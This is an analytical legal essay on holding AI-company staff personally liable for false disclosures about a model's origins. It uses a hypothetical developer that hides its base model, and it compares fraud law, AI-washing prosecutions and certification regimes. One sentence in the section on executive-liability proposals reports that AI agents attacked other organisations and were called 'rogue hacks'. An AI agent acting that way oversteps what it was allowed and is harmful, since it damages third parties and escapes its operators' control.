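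State criminal law is a better fit. In New York, a person commits a misdemeanour by presenting a written statement to a public office for filing that they know contains false information. The offence becomes a felony, punishable by up to four years in prison, if the person intended to defraud the state. New York's courts have not required a financial loss, and have applied the felony to false filings that interfered with the state's liquor regulator. Naming a founder in place of the foreign fund behind him could fall under the same rule.

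California makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office, although its courts don't treat every document as an instrument. The state doesn't require AI developers to file ownership information, but prosecutors could try to apply the offence to a false risk summary. Illinois's perjury law generally requires an oath or affirmation, so whether it covers a false ownership filing would depend on whether the form includes one.

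### Wire fraud and securities fraud

A person commits wire fraud by using interstate communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through a material falsehood, with intent to defraud. An email, video call or payment usually meets the interstate communications requirement.

A seller can commit wire fraud even if the product works. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won painting work on public projects in Pennsylvania by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction without requiring proof that the contractor meant to cause a financial loss. By the same reasoning, a manager who knowingly lied about Heron's base model to win a customer's money could not defend the lie by showing that Heron gives good answers. The lie would still have to be material to the purchase.

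To convict someone of securities fraud, prosecutors must prove that the person acted willfully. In a civil case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recklessness can be enough, and negligence is enough under parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers offers and sales of securities.

Several people may contribute to one false statement to investors. Under *Janus* (2011), the person who "makes" the statement is the one with ultimate authority over its content, often the chief executive rather than the employee who drafted the slides. But under *Lorenzo* (2019), someone who knowingly passes on another person's falsehood to investors can also be liable for fraud. The SEC can also pursue people who knowingly or recklessly give substantial help to a fraud, but private investors cannot do so under the main antifraud rule.

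### Federal Trade Commission and state consumer cases

If Northmere deceives its customers, the Federal Trade Commission can name an executive in its case. Once the agency proves the company's deception, it can obtain an order against an individual who took part in the deceptive practice or had authority to control it. To make that person pay, the agency generally must also prove that they knew of the misrepresentation, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out.

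In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court made payment less likely by stopping the agency from recovering customers' money through its usual court route. The main risk to an executive from a first false claim about a base model would therefore be the order.

Such an order can still apply after someone moves to another company. In 2023 the agency finalised one against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, over poor data security. It requires Rellas to set up a security programme at certain companies he may run in future. A similar order for an AI executive might require records to support every future claim about a model's origin.

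State consumer laws can also apply to individuals. California's courts have held executives liable under the Unfair Competition Law for practices they personally took part in. In New York, the Attorney General can sue any person who repeatedly commits fraud in running a business, and does not have to prove intent.

| Route | State of mind | Main consequence for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to the federal government | Knowing and willful | Up to 5 years in prison |
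| False filing in New York | Knowledge; intent to defraud for the felony | Up to 364 days, or 4 years for the felony |
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | Up to 20 years |
| Criminal securities fraud | Willful | Up to 20 years |
| SEC civil case | Intent or recklessness; sometimes negligence | Penalties, repayment, a ban on running public companies |
| Federal Trade Commission | None for an order; knowledge for payment | An order, and sometimes payment |

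In the criminal cases, prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in the civil ones.

### Cases over false claims about AI

The best-known criminal case is against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate in about 2018 and was its chief executive. Prosecutors and the SEC filed parallel cases on 9 April 2025. Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025) describe them as the first cases under the Trump administration over false claims about AI, often called "AI washing". According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), Saniger raised more than $42 million by selling shares in the private company while making false statements about its use of AI.

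Saniger allegedly told investors that Nate's AI completed online purchases without human involvement. The indictment puts the actual automation rate at "effectively zero percent", according to Morris (2025). It alleges that hundreds of overseas contractors completed the purchases, and that Saniger had bought Nate's AI technology from a third party. Prosecutors say he had described the technology to investors as proprietary, GMA News reports. The alleged misstatement about the technology's origin resembles a dispute about a hidden base model, though the main alleged lie was about what the technology could do.

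Prosecutors allege that Saniger knew Nate's automation rate and hid it from investors and most employees. If they prove he hid it from employees, that would be important evidence of knowledge, because a founder who believed the product worked would have less reason to hide its results. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) notes that he also allegedly profited by selling some of his own shares. That would suggest a motive, but founders also sell shares for ordinary reasons.

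The indictment has one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. The SEC's civil case adds a claim under section 17(a). Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that let him live in Spain. At that point no court had found that he committed fraud.

The SEC alleged that Kubient, an advertising company, claimed in its offering documents that its AI prevented about 300 per cent more fraud than rival products, when it had analysed no actual data. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, reports that Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a sentence of one year and one day. His plea doesn't prove every allegation in the SEC's complaint.

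In 2024 the SEC also settled with Rimar Capital chief executive Itai Liptz and a board member over claims about an AI trading platform. Both agreed to pay penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

The closest parallel involving a hidden supplier is the conviction of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. The company secretly ran many tests on other manufacturers' machines while promoting its own. In 2022 a jury found Holmes guilty of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Her false claims covered much more than the machines, so the case doesn't show that hiding a supplier alone would be enough for a conviction.

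| Individual | Claim in dispute | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Saniger, Nate | AI completed purchases without people | Charged; pleaded not guilty |
| Former chief executive, Kubient | AI detected advertising fraud | Pleaded guilty in the criminal case |
| Itai Liptz, Rimar Capital | AI ran a trading platform | Settled without admitting or denying the findings |
| Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos | The company's own machines could run its tests | Convicted by a jury |

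Some fraud cases against heads of AI companies fall outside this group. The Justice Department's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges against Joanna Smith-Griffin of AllHere Education, but the alleged lies were mainly about revenue and customers.

Quinn Emanuel argues that the SEC's AI cases apply old principles to a new industry. These cases follow earlier ones in which a company claimed a technical ability that it lacked, or that secretly relied on manual work or other companies' equipment. An undisclosed base model could fit this pattern if investors paid for Northmere's supposed ability to train models itself. It would fit less well if they cared only about sales.

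### Four people and one hidden base model

Suppose a federal agency asks bidders to list every earlier model whose weights they used to make their product. Northmere's engineer writes in the draft that Heron 2 started from Aldwick's weights. A manager deletes this and enters "None". A lawyer files the form. Three weeks later the chief executive tells investors that Northmere trained Heron 2 from scratch, and the investors buy $200 million of new shares.

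| Person | Main exposure | Evidence an enforcer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Little, unless they help with the deception | A false answer to an investigator, an altered log, or other help after learning of the change |
| Manager | False statement to a federal agency; wire fraud | The edit history, and proof that the manager understood the question and knew the answer was false |
| Lawyer | Little if unaware; the same offences if aware | Proof that the lawyer read the earlier draft or deliberately avoided it |
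| Chief executive | Securities fraud and wire fraud | The words used, their importance to investors, and proof that the chief executive knew or was reckless |

The engineer knew the truth and wrote it down accurately, so is likely to be the prosecution's best witness. Knowing about a colleague's false statement is not normally a crime, and an ordinary employee has no general duty to report one to the government. But the engineer could be liable if they edited the training log to match the form, because falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

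The manager faces the greatest risk of liability for the form. The edit history would show who entered "None" and when, but not why. The manager might say that the question seemed to cover only models licensed for a fee, and Aldwick's was free. A message such as "we'll lose the bid if they see this" would make that explanation hard to believe. The manager's bonus for winning the contract would be weaker evidence, because someone who stood to earn it could still have made an honest mistake.

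If Northmere won the contract and billed the agency, the manager could also be personally liable under the False Claims Act for causing a false claim. The manager faces less risk of liability over the share sale, because the SEC would have to show that the manager helped mislead investors, for example by supplying the words "from scratch" for the presentation.

The lawyer filed the false document but committed no crime if the final draft was the only one they saw. A reply from the lawyer discussing the deleted sentence would prove that they had read an earlier draft, whereas finding that draft in their inbox would not. Investigators may struggle to obtain such a reply because communications between Northmere and its lawyer are normally privileged. The privilege does not protect communications that the company used to further a crime or fraud, but prosecutors would need some other evidence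 of the crime or fraud before a court let them read the messages. A lawyer who knowingly helped could also lose their licence.

The chief executive had ultimate authority over the statement to investors and therefore made it. The remaining dispute would be about what the chief executive knew. Northmere did only about 27 per cent of the computing behind Heron 2, so the chief executive approved a budget for only part of the work. An executive with a technical background might have realised that the budget was too small to train such a model from scratch, but one from sales might not have. An email in which the finance chief asked how Northmere had saved almost three quarters of the expected cost would be far more useful to prosecutors than the budget alone.

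Perhaps none of the four committed a crime. If the manager honestly misread the question and nobody warned the lawyer or the chief executive, prosecutors could not convict anyone by combining the engineer's knowledge with the lawyer's filing. Northmere itself might still be liable under a law that doesn't require intent.

The manager's liability also depends on where Northmere filed the form. If the company had filed it only with New York, section 1001 would not ordinarily apply, and the manager's main risk would be the state offence of filing a false document. The chief executive's risk would be the same, because it depends on what the investors heard.

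### Relying on subordinates and avoiding the truth

Chief executives cannot check every training log, so they have to rely on their staff. Honest reliance is a defence to a charge that requires intent, even if the executive was careless. Where negligence is enough for liability, the reliance must also be reasonable. A court would look at whether the executive asked someone who was in a position to know, whether that person had the relevant facts, and whether there were warning signs.

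The chief executive would have a strong defence if they asked the engineer directly and received a false answer, but a weaker one if the answer came from the marketing department. If the engineer had already sent a warning, the executive would need to explain what was done about it.

Relying on a lawyer works similarly. The executive has to give the lawyer all the important facts, ask whether the planned conduct is lawful, and follow the advice in good faith. A lawyer's approval of the phrase "from scratch" would not help an executive who hadn't mentioned Aldwick's model. Using the defence also usually waives privilege over the advice, so the company may have to disclose its other messages with the lawyer on the subject.

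Someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth can be treated as knowing it. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test criminal courts also use, the person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid confirming it.

| What the chief executive did | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Never thought about whether Heron 2 had a base model | At most negligence |
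| Repeated the claim despite an obvious conflict with a report on their desk | Possibly recklessness |
| Suspected the truth and told the engineer not to put the base model in writing | Probably deliberate ignorance |
| Read the engineer's draft and understood it | Actual knowledge |

The boundary between the second and third rows matters because recklessness can support an SEC case but normally not a wire fraud conviction. Prosecutors like the doctrine of deliberate ignorance because it stops executives from avoiding liability by staying uninformed. Defence lawyers object that juries may confuse deliberate ignorance with carelessness, especially when they know the outcome. An instruction such as "don't send me that" is clear evidence of deliberate ignorance only if the executive already suspected what the document contained.

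In its case over Kubient's AI claims, the SEC also charged the company's former finance chief and the head of the board's audit committee, neither of whom had invented the claims. It alleged that they learned of the problem and failed to investigate it properly. The lesson for Northmere's directors is to have someone independent look into an engineer's warning and to record the answer before anyone repeats the claim.

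### Indemnities and insurance

An executive who is liable may still pay little or nothing, because many American companies promise to indemnify their officers, which means covering their legal costs and some of the sums they owe to others. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, a company can generally do this only if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful.

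The company can pay an officer's legal costs as they arise, provided the officer promises to repay the money if it turns out they weren't entitled to it. If Northmere advanced $3 million for the manager's defence and a jury then convicted the manager of knowingly lying, Northmere could demand the money back. But it might never recover the money if the manager had spent their savings and gone to prison.

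Ordinary employees have some protection too. California requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs or following instructions. This applies even if the instructions were unlawful, unless the employee believed at the time that they were. The rule could help an engineer who unknowingly prepared a false table, but it would not help a manager who deleted the base model knowing that the law required keeping it.

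Directors' and officers' insurance can pay when the company is bankrupt or the law forbids it to indemnify the individual. These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but many apply the exclusion only after a final court decision. An executive who settles without admitting wrongdoing may therefore keep the cover, while one who pleads guilty usually loses it. The insurer will often pay defence costs while the case is pending. Fines are often uninsurable, and SEC settlements normally forbid the individual to seek reimbursement for a penalty.

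One person's lie can also endanger a colleague's insurance coverage. If Northmere's manager had told the insurer that the company knew of no false statements about its products, the insurer might try to cancel the policy for everyone. A severability clause, under which the insurer considers each person's knowledge separately, would protect the lawyer and the engineer. Both should check whether the policy covers them, since some policies insure employees below the rank of officer only against securities claims.

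## Naming a responsible person in advance

After Northmere's manager deleted the base model from the bid, investigators had to work out from drafts and emails who knew the truth. A law can make that easier by requiring a particular person to vouch for a disclosure before the company files it. That person has a reason to check the disclosure while the records are fresh, and will struggle to argue later that checking was somebody else's job.

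The person a company names may have any of four roles, and most of them can lead to personal liability.

| Role | What the person must do | What happens to them if the filing is false |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Receive questions from officials | Nothing, if this is their only role |
| Signatory | Declare that the filing is true, usually as far as they know | They may be liable if they knew it was false |
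| Manager with a defined duty | Take reasonable steps to keep the filing accurate | They may be liable for not taking those steps, even if they signed nothing |
| Responsible officer | Use their authority to prevent violations | They may be liable because they could have prevented it, even if they knew nothing |

### Certified accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302, codified in the U.S. Code as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2002) warned clients that signers could not make even inconsequential changes to the certification's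 fixed wording. According to GAO's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, the company must also maintain and regularly evaluate procedures for getting the necessary information into its reports.

Section 906 requires a second certificate and makes it a crime to sign one knowing that the report does not meet the requirements, so honest ignorance is a defence. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* gives the maximum penalty as a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the person acted willfully.

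The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels (2002) noted that the Act set no criminal penalty for an officer who refused to sign, but that the market would probably react badly. A finance chief who doubts a figure can therefore use the threat of refusing to sign in an internal argument.

The section 302 certificate covers the whole report, not only the accounts. If Northmere were listed and stated in its annual report that it had trained Heron 2 from scratch, two executives would already have to certify that claim. The certificate would not cover the same claim in a launch post, and a private company does not have to certify anything under the Act.

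The certificates have been less useful to prosecutors than the penalties suggest. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Carter Ledyard's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020) reviewed five years of SEC cases and found the agency disinclined to act on a false certificate without underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity.

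There is better evidence that the Act as a whole changed how companies behaved. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the Act passed, companies manipulated their accounts less but more often changed their real operations to reach a profit target, for example by cutting discretionary spending. Certification may have had little to do with this, because the Act also changed auditing and the scandals had made people more cautious. But the shift suggests a risk that an AI developer whose executives must certify a filing might keep it truthful and move its exaggerations to documents that nobody certifies.

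### New York's cybersecurity certification

New York's Department of Financial Services, which also houses the state's new AI office, requires each bank, insurer and other company it licenses to file a certificate every April about its compliance with the department's cybersecurity rules in the previous year. The company's highest-ranking executive signs it together with the chief information security officer or, if there isn't one, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity, according to the text of *500.17(b)(2)* on myctrl.tools.

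The second signature is meant to come from someone who knows the technical work. It may add nothing in a small firm, where one person may hold both positions. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for insurance agents, tells members that such a person signs in both spaces.

Under the original rule, a company that found any violation, however minor or quickly fixed, could not certify compliance for that year, as JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains. This left honest companies with nothing suitable to file. The department later amended the rule so that a company either certifies "material" compliance or files an acknowledgement stating which sections it violated, how seriously, and when it will fix the violations. The company must keep the supporting documents for five years.

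The rule specifies no state of mind for a false certificate and no separate penalty for the person who signs it, although the department considers whether a violation was deliberate when setting penalties. Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series* warns that the signer could be personally liable. In the best-known cases, the companies paid the penalties. In 2022 the department fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million for failures in its anti-money-laundering and cybersecurity programmes, and found that it should not have certified compliance. Such cases show that some companies signed certificates they couldn't support, but they don't show how many others improved their security before signing.

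An acknowledgement would suit statements about a model's origins. If Northmere had deleted its early snapshots, its chief executive could say so instead of having to either file a certificate nobody could support or file nothing.

### Officers who could have prevented a violation

American food and drug law goes further. The government charged Acme Markets, a national food chain, and its president, John Park, after inspectors found rodent contamination in a Baltimore warehouse. Park ran the company, which had about 36,000 employees, from another city. He conceded that sanitation was one of the things he was "responsible for in the entire operation of the company", but said he had delegated it to people he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. He had received an earlier warning about a Philadelphia warehouse,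 so he had reason to know that his system of delegation wasn't working.

Under this responsible-corporate-officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. They don't have to prove that the officer knew about it or was even careless. Kelley Drye's *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* describes a high duty of vigilance. The main defence is that the officer was powerless to prevent the violation. A job title alone does not determine liability, because a later appeal decision, which the FDA reproduces, went beyond by-laws and operating procedures to the officer's actual responsibility. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an Iowa egg company after a salmonella outbreak, though prosecutors had not shown that either knew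 the eggs were contaminated.

WilmerHale's *The Crime of Doing Nothing* calls this "strict, vicarious liability" and says the real crime is "being in the wrong position at the wrong time". The firm defends companies and executives, but its objection is a serious one when the penalty is prison. The usual answer is that the officer can inspect a warehouse and customers cannot.

Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, gives a rare account by an executive who bore this kind of responsibility. He co-founded a company that sells hair growth supplements, which fall under the same food and drug law, and now invests in AI developers including Anthropic and xAI. He writes that because he was personally responsible, he pushed his teams to find risks that weren't on any checklist, and bad news reached him early. This is one founder's recollection of a successful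 company, so it is weak evidence about executives in general.

None of the three state frontier laws creates a crime of this kind. An enforcer might still try the doctrine in California, where an appeals court in *People v. Roscoe* (2008) applied it to civil penalties over a leaking petrol tank. The doctrine is a poor fit for SB 53's ban on false statements, because the ban exempts statements that are honest and reasonable. An enforcer could more plausibly test it against a failure to publish a transparency report.

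### Named managers in Britain

The *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, send certain online services a binding request for information. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to be able to ensure that it complies. The company must tell the manager, and the request must explain what could happen to that person.

The company commits an offence if it then knowingly or recklessly supplies materially false information. The manager commits a separate offence if they failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent this, even if they did not write, sign or suspect the false answer. The manager has a defence if they can show that they did not know they had been named, or were not a senior manager when the company gave the answer. The maximum penalty is two years in prison for false information and a fine for failing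 to answer.

Suppose a similar law had applied when Northmere's manager replaced Aldwick's model with "None", and Northmere had named its head of training as the responsible person. Reasonable steps might have included comparing the final form with the training log and locking the answer so that nobody could change it without being noticed. If the head of training had done neither, they could be guilty of an offence even without knowing about the change. But if Aldwick had deceived everyone at Northmere, the company would probably have committed no offence, so neither would the head of training.

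Britain does not appear to have tested this power. Asked about prosecutions and fines in March 2026, a minister listed investigations into 94 sites and eight fines totalling £2 million, but no prosecutions (Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023*, 2026). Some companies ignore requests despite the threat. In December 2025, Ofcom fined a file-sharing service £20,000 for doing so (Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act*, 2025). The American forum 4chan has refused to pay its fine and disputes Ofcom's jurisdiction (MLex's *Data Privacy & Security*).

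The main weakness is that the named person may be abroad. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) says the regulator had sent 197 requests to businesses with American addresses by late February, none of them through the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with criminal evidence. A manager in San Francisco who never visits Britain has little to fear unless American authorities cooperate.

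### Fines on responsible staff in China

China can fine an individual without first requiring a signature. Its amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* explains that, for the most serious breaches of security duties, regulators can fine the "directly responsible persons-in-charge" and other directly responsible staff between 200,000 and 1 million yuan (up to about $140,000). For lesser breaches that a company refuses to correct or that cause harm, responsible individuals can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

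Regulators choose whom to fine after a violation, but the company may have made that choice easy by naming a responsible person in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* lists designating a person in charge of cybersecurity as one of a business's general duties.

The fining provisions do not specify a state of mind. Under China's general law on administrative penalties, someone who can prove they were not at fault is normally not penalised, and prompt correction can reduce a penalty. The law firm Fangda Partners says the higher fines are meant to give those in charge a reason to invest in security, but it is too early to tell whether they do. In 2022, regulators had already fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The personal fines were far smaller, but an executive may care more about a fine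 that their employer cannot treat as a business expense.

These rules punish poor security, so a false claim about a base model would not normally fall under them.

| Regime | State of mind | Main defence | Maximum for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | Knowing, or willful for the higher penalty | The signer did not know | $5 million and 20 years |
| New York cybersecurity certificate | None specified | Records that support the certificate | No separate personal penalty in the rule |
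| *Park* doctrine in food and drug law | None | The officer had no power to prevent or correct the violation | 1 year for a first offence |
| UK Online Safety Act, false information | Company knew or was reckless; manager failed to take reasonable steps | The manager took those steps or did not know they had been named | 2 years |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | None specified | Proof that the person was not at fault | 1 million yuan |

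### What AI rules assign now

The AI laws have developers name people mostly so that officials know whom to contact, as in New York and Illinois ownership filings. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance in its framework, but lets the developer decide who is responsible for what.

The EU's code of practice is more specific about roles. Companies that sign its safety chapter divide responsibility for systemic risk among a board-level body that oversees it, managers in charge of particular risks (such as the heads of research or product), a function that supports and monitors them, and internal auditors. Under the copyright chapter, companies assign responsibility for their copyright policy and give copyright holders a point of contact. With a good record of these assignments, the AI Office would know whom to ask about a false answer, but the record wouldn't make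 that person liable for a fine under the AI Act.

The penalties in the Illinois law apply to the developer, not to its outside auditor. An auditor that approved a false ownership list would be more likely to face a claim from its client, or professional discipline if it held a licence. Financial auditors face more pressure. Sarbanes-Oxley created a board that inspects their firms and can fine or bar individual auditors, and since 2017 the firms have had to publicly name the partner in charge of each listed company's audit. This links the partner's reputation to the audit, whereas an AI safety auditor may be able to avoid being associated with a bad audit by changing firms.

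In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to send the Attorney General a yearly compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The bill would also have forbidden auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 does not require such a signature.

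### Proposals for executive liability

After OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, several writers and politicians called for stronger liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A "developer" may be a company, so the bill would not necessarily make any executive personally liable.

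In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that existing law can already deal with the damage from AI and that executives need to face the prospect of jail. He prefers this to a new regulator because he doesn't trust the current administration to run one. He doesn't trust its Justice Department to bring the cases either, so prosecution would fall to other enforcers, which makes the threat of jail less certain. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) likewise asks whether executives would adopt stronger safeguards if they faced prosecution for their systems' crimes.

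These proposals are mainly about what AI systems do, so a lie about Heron's base model would matter under them only if it had some connection to the harm. Tsetis comes closer to addressing disclosure. He wants personal consequences for leaders who hide problems from regulators and the public, but leaves open whether those consequences should be civil or criminal. He also notes that the accord several AI companies signed at the White House in September, which includes independent audits and board-level safety oversight, is voluntary.

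### Whether a signature would make disclosures more accurate

Certification helps mainly before the filing, because a chief executive who has to sign will ask who checked the base model, and the head of training will ask the engineer. Many listed companies have built a chain of internal certificates for this purpose, with each manager vouching for part of the accounts. At Northmere, such a chain would have required the engineer to confirm the final answer, "None", and the engineer would have objected.

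But a long chain can also give a false impression of certainty. Suppose an account of Heron's training combines reports from 20 teams, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the whole account is right is:

0.98^20 ≈ 67 per cent

The signatory would have a one in three chance of certifying something false, even though every team was careful. A chief executive cannot check 20 teams' work on thousands of datasets, but can check a few facts that have clear records, such as which weights the training began from, who owns more than 5 per cent of the company, and how many operations the company's own runs used. Certification suits these facts much better than it suits a claim that a list of training data is complete.

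Companies can also use a named person as a scapegoat. Northmere could appoint a junior "head of provenance" with no authority over the engineers, and blame that person when a filing proved false. Britain's definition of a senior manager makes this harder, and Sarbanes-Oxley prevents it by making the top two executives responsible. The worry is realistic, because when the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements about security, the only individual it charged was the information security chief. A judge dismissed most of the claims, and the agency dropped the rest in 2025.

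A frightened signatory may also disclose too much. Northmere could attach 300 pages of logs and mention Aldwick's model on page 240, or write that its training data "may include" almost anything. A fixed form with short answers would limit this, provided that it let signatories say when they were unsure. New York's experience with all-or-nothing certificates shows the problem with forms that don't allow this.

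On balance, requiring a senior executive to certify a few central facts seems worthwhile. It takes little work if the company has kept good records, and it forces a company with poor records to discover that they are poor. Liability should depend on knowledge or recklessness. The *Park* approach would be hard to justify here, because a false statement about a model's origins may begin at another company. Prosecutors could argue that Northmere's chief executive could have stopped Aldwick's lie from spreading by choosing a different base model, and on that reasoning the defence of powerlessness would almost never succeed.

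### A model certification

A certificate can protect an honest signatory by stating how the company knows each fact. Northmere's certificate for Heron 2 might read:

> Origin of Heron 2, as of 1 March 2027
>
> 1. Facts known. Northmere began training from weights that Aldwick published. The signatories approved this choice and know of no other model whose weights Northmere used.
> 2. Facts verified. Northmere's own training took 3 × 10^25 operations. The lead engineer calculated this from the training logs, and the finance department confirmed it against the cloud bills.
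> 3. Facts taken from suppliers. Aldwick states in a written warranty that it started from no earlier model and used 8 × 10^25 operations. Northmere compared Aldwick's weights with those of 60 open models and found no match. It has not seen Aldwick's training logs. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations depends on Aldwick's figure.
> 4. Facts not known. Northmere does not know whether Aldwick trained its model on other models' outputs.
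> 5. Checks and corrections. The signatories asked the lead engineer whether anything here is false or misleading, and attach the engineer's written answer. Northmere will correct any error within ten working days of discovering it.
>
> Signatures: chief executive; head of training

The total appears under suppliers even though Northmere verified part of it, because a sum is only as reliable as its least reliable figure.

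Now suppose that Aldwick lied and had really started from a Chinese model. The certificate contains no false statement about this, since Aldwick did give the warranty and Northmere did make the comparison. The signatories' position would change if the facts were different:

| What happened at Northmere | Which statement is false | Position of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| It made the comparison and found nothing | None | Not liable, but Northmere must correct the filing once it learns the truth |
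| It never made the comparison | The description of the check, in part 3 | Liable if they knew or were reckless |
| An engineer found a match and hid it from them | "Found no match", in part 3 | A good defence if they had asked and had no reason for doubt |
| An engineer found a match and told them | "Found no match", in part 3 | Liable for a knowing falsehood |
| They wrote "Heron 2 contains no Chinese model" under facts known | That sentence | Probably reckless, because they had only Aldwick's word |

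The obvious way to abuse this form is to list every inconvenient fact under suppliers. The rules should therefore let a company use that part only for facts it cannot check from its own records, and should require it to run any simple and obvious test, such as comparing weights. A buyer could then easily see how much of Heron's history depended on Aldwick's word.

Somebody at Aldwick should also have to answer for the original lie, although the state frontier laws don't cover Aldwick. A certification rule would work better if it required any company whose computing counts towards a covered model to certify its own part. Otherwise, the signatories at Northmere could do everything right and still no one would have signed the false claim about Aldwick's model.
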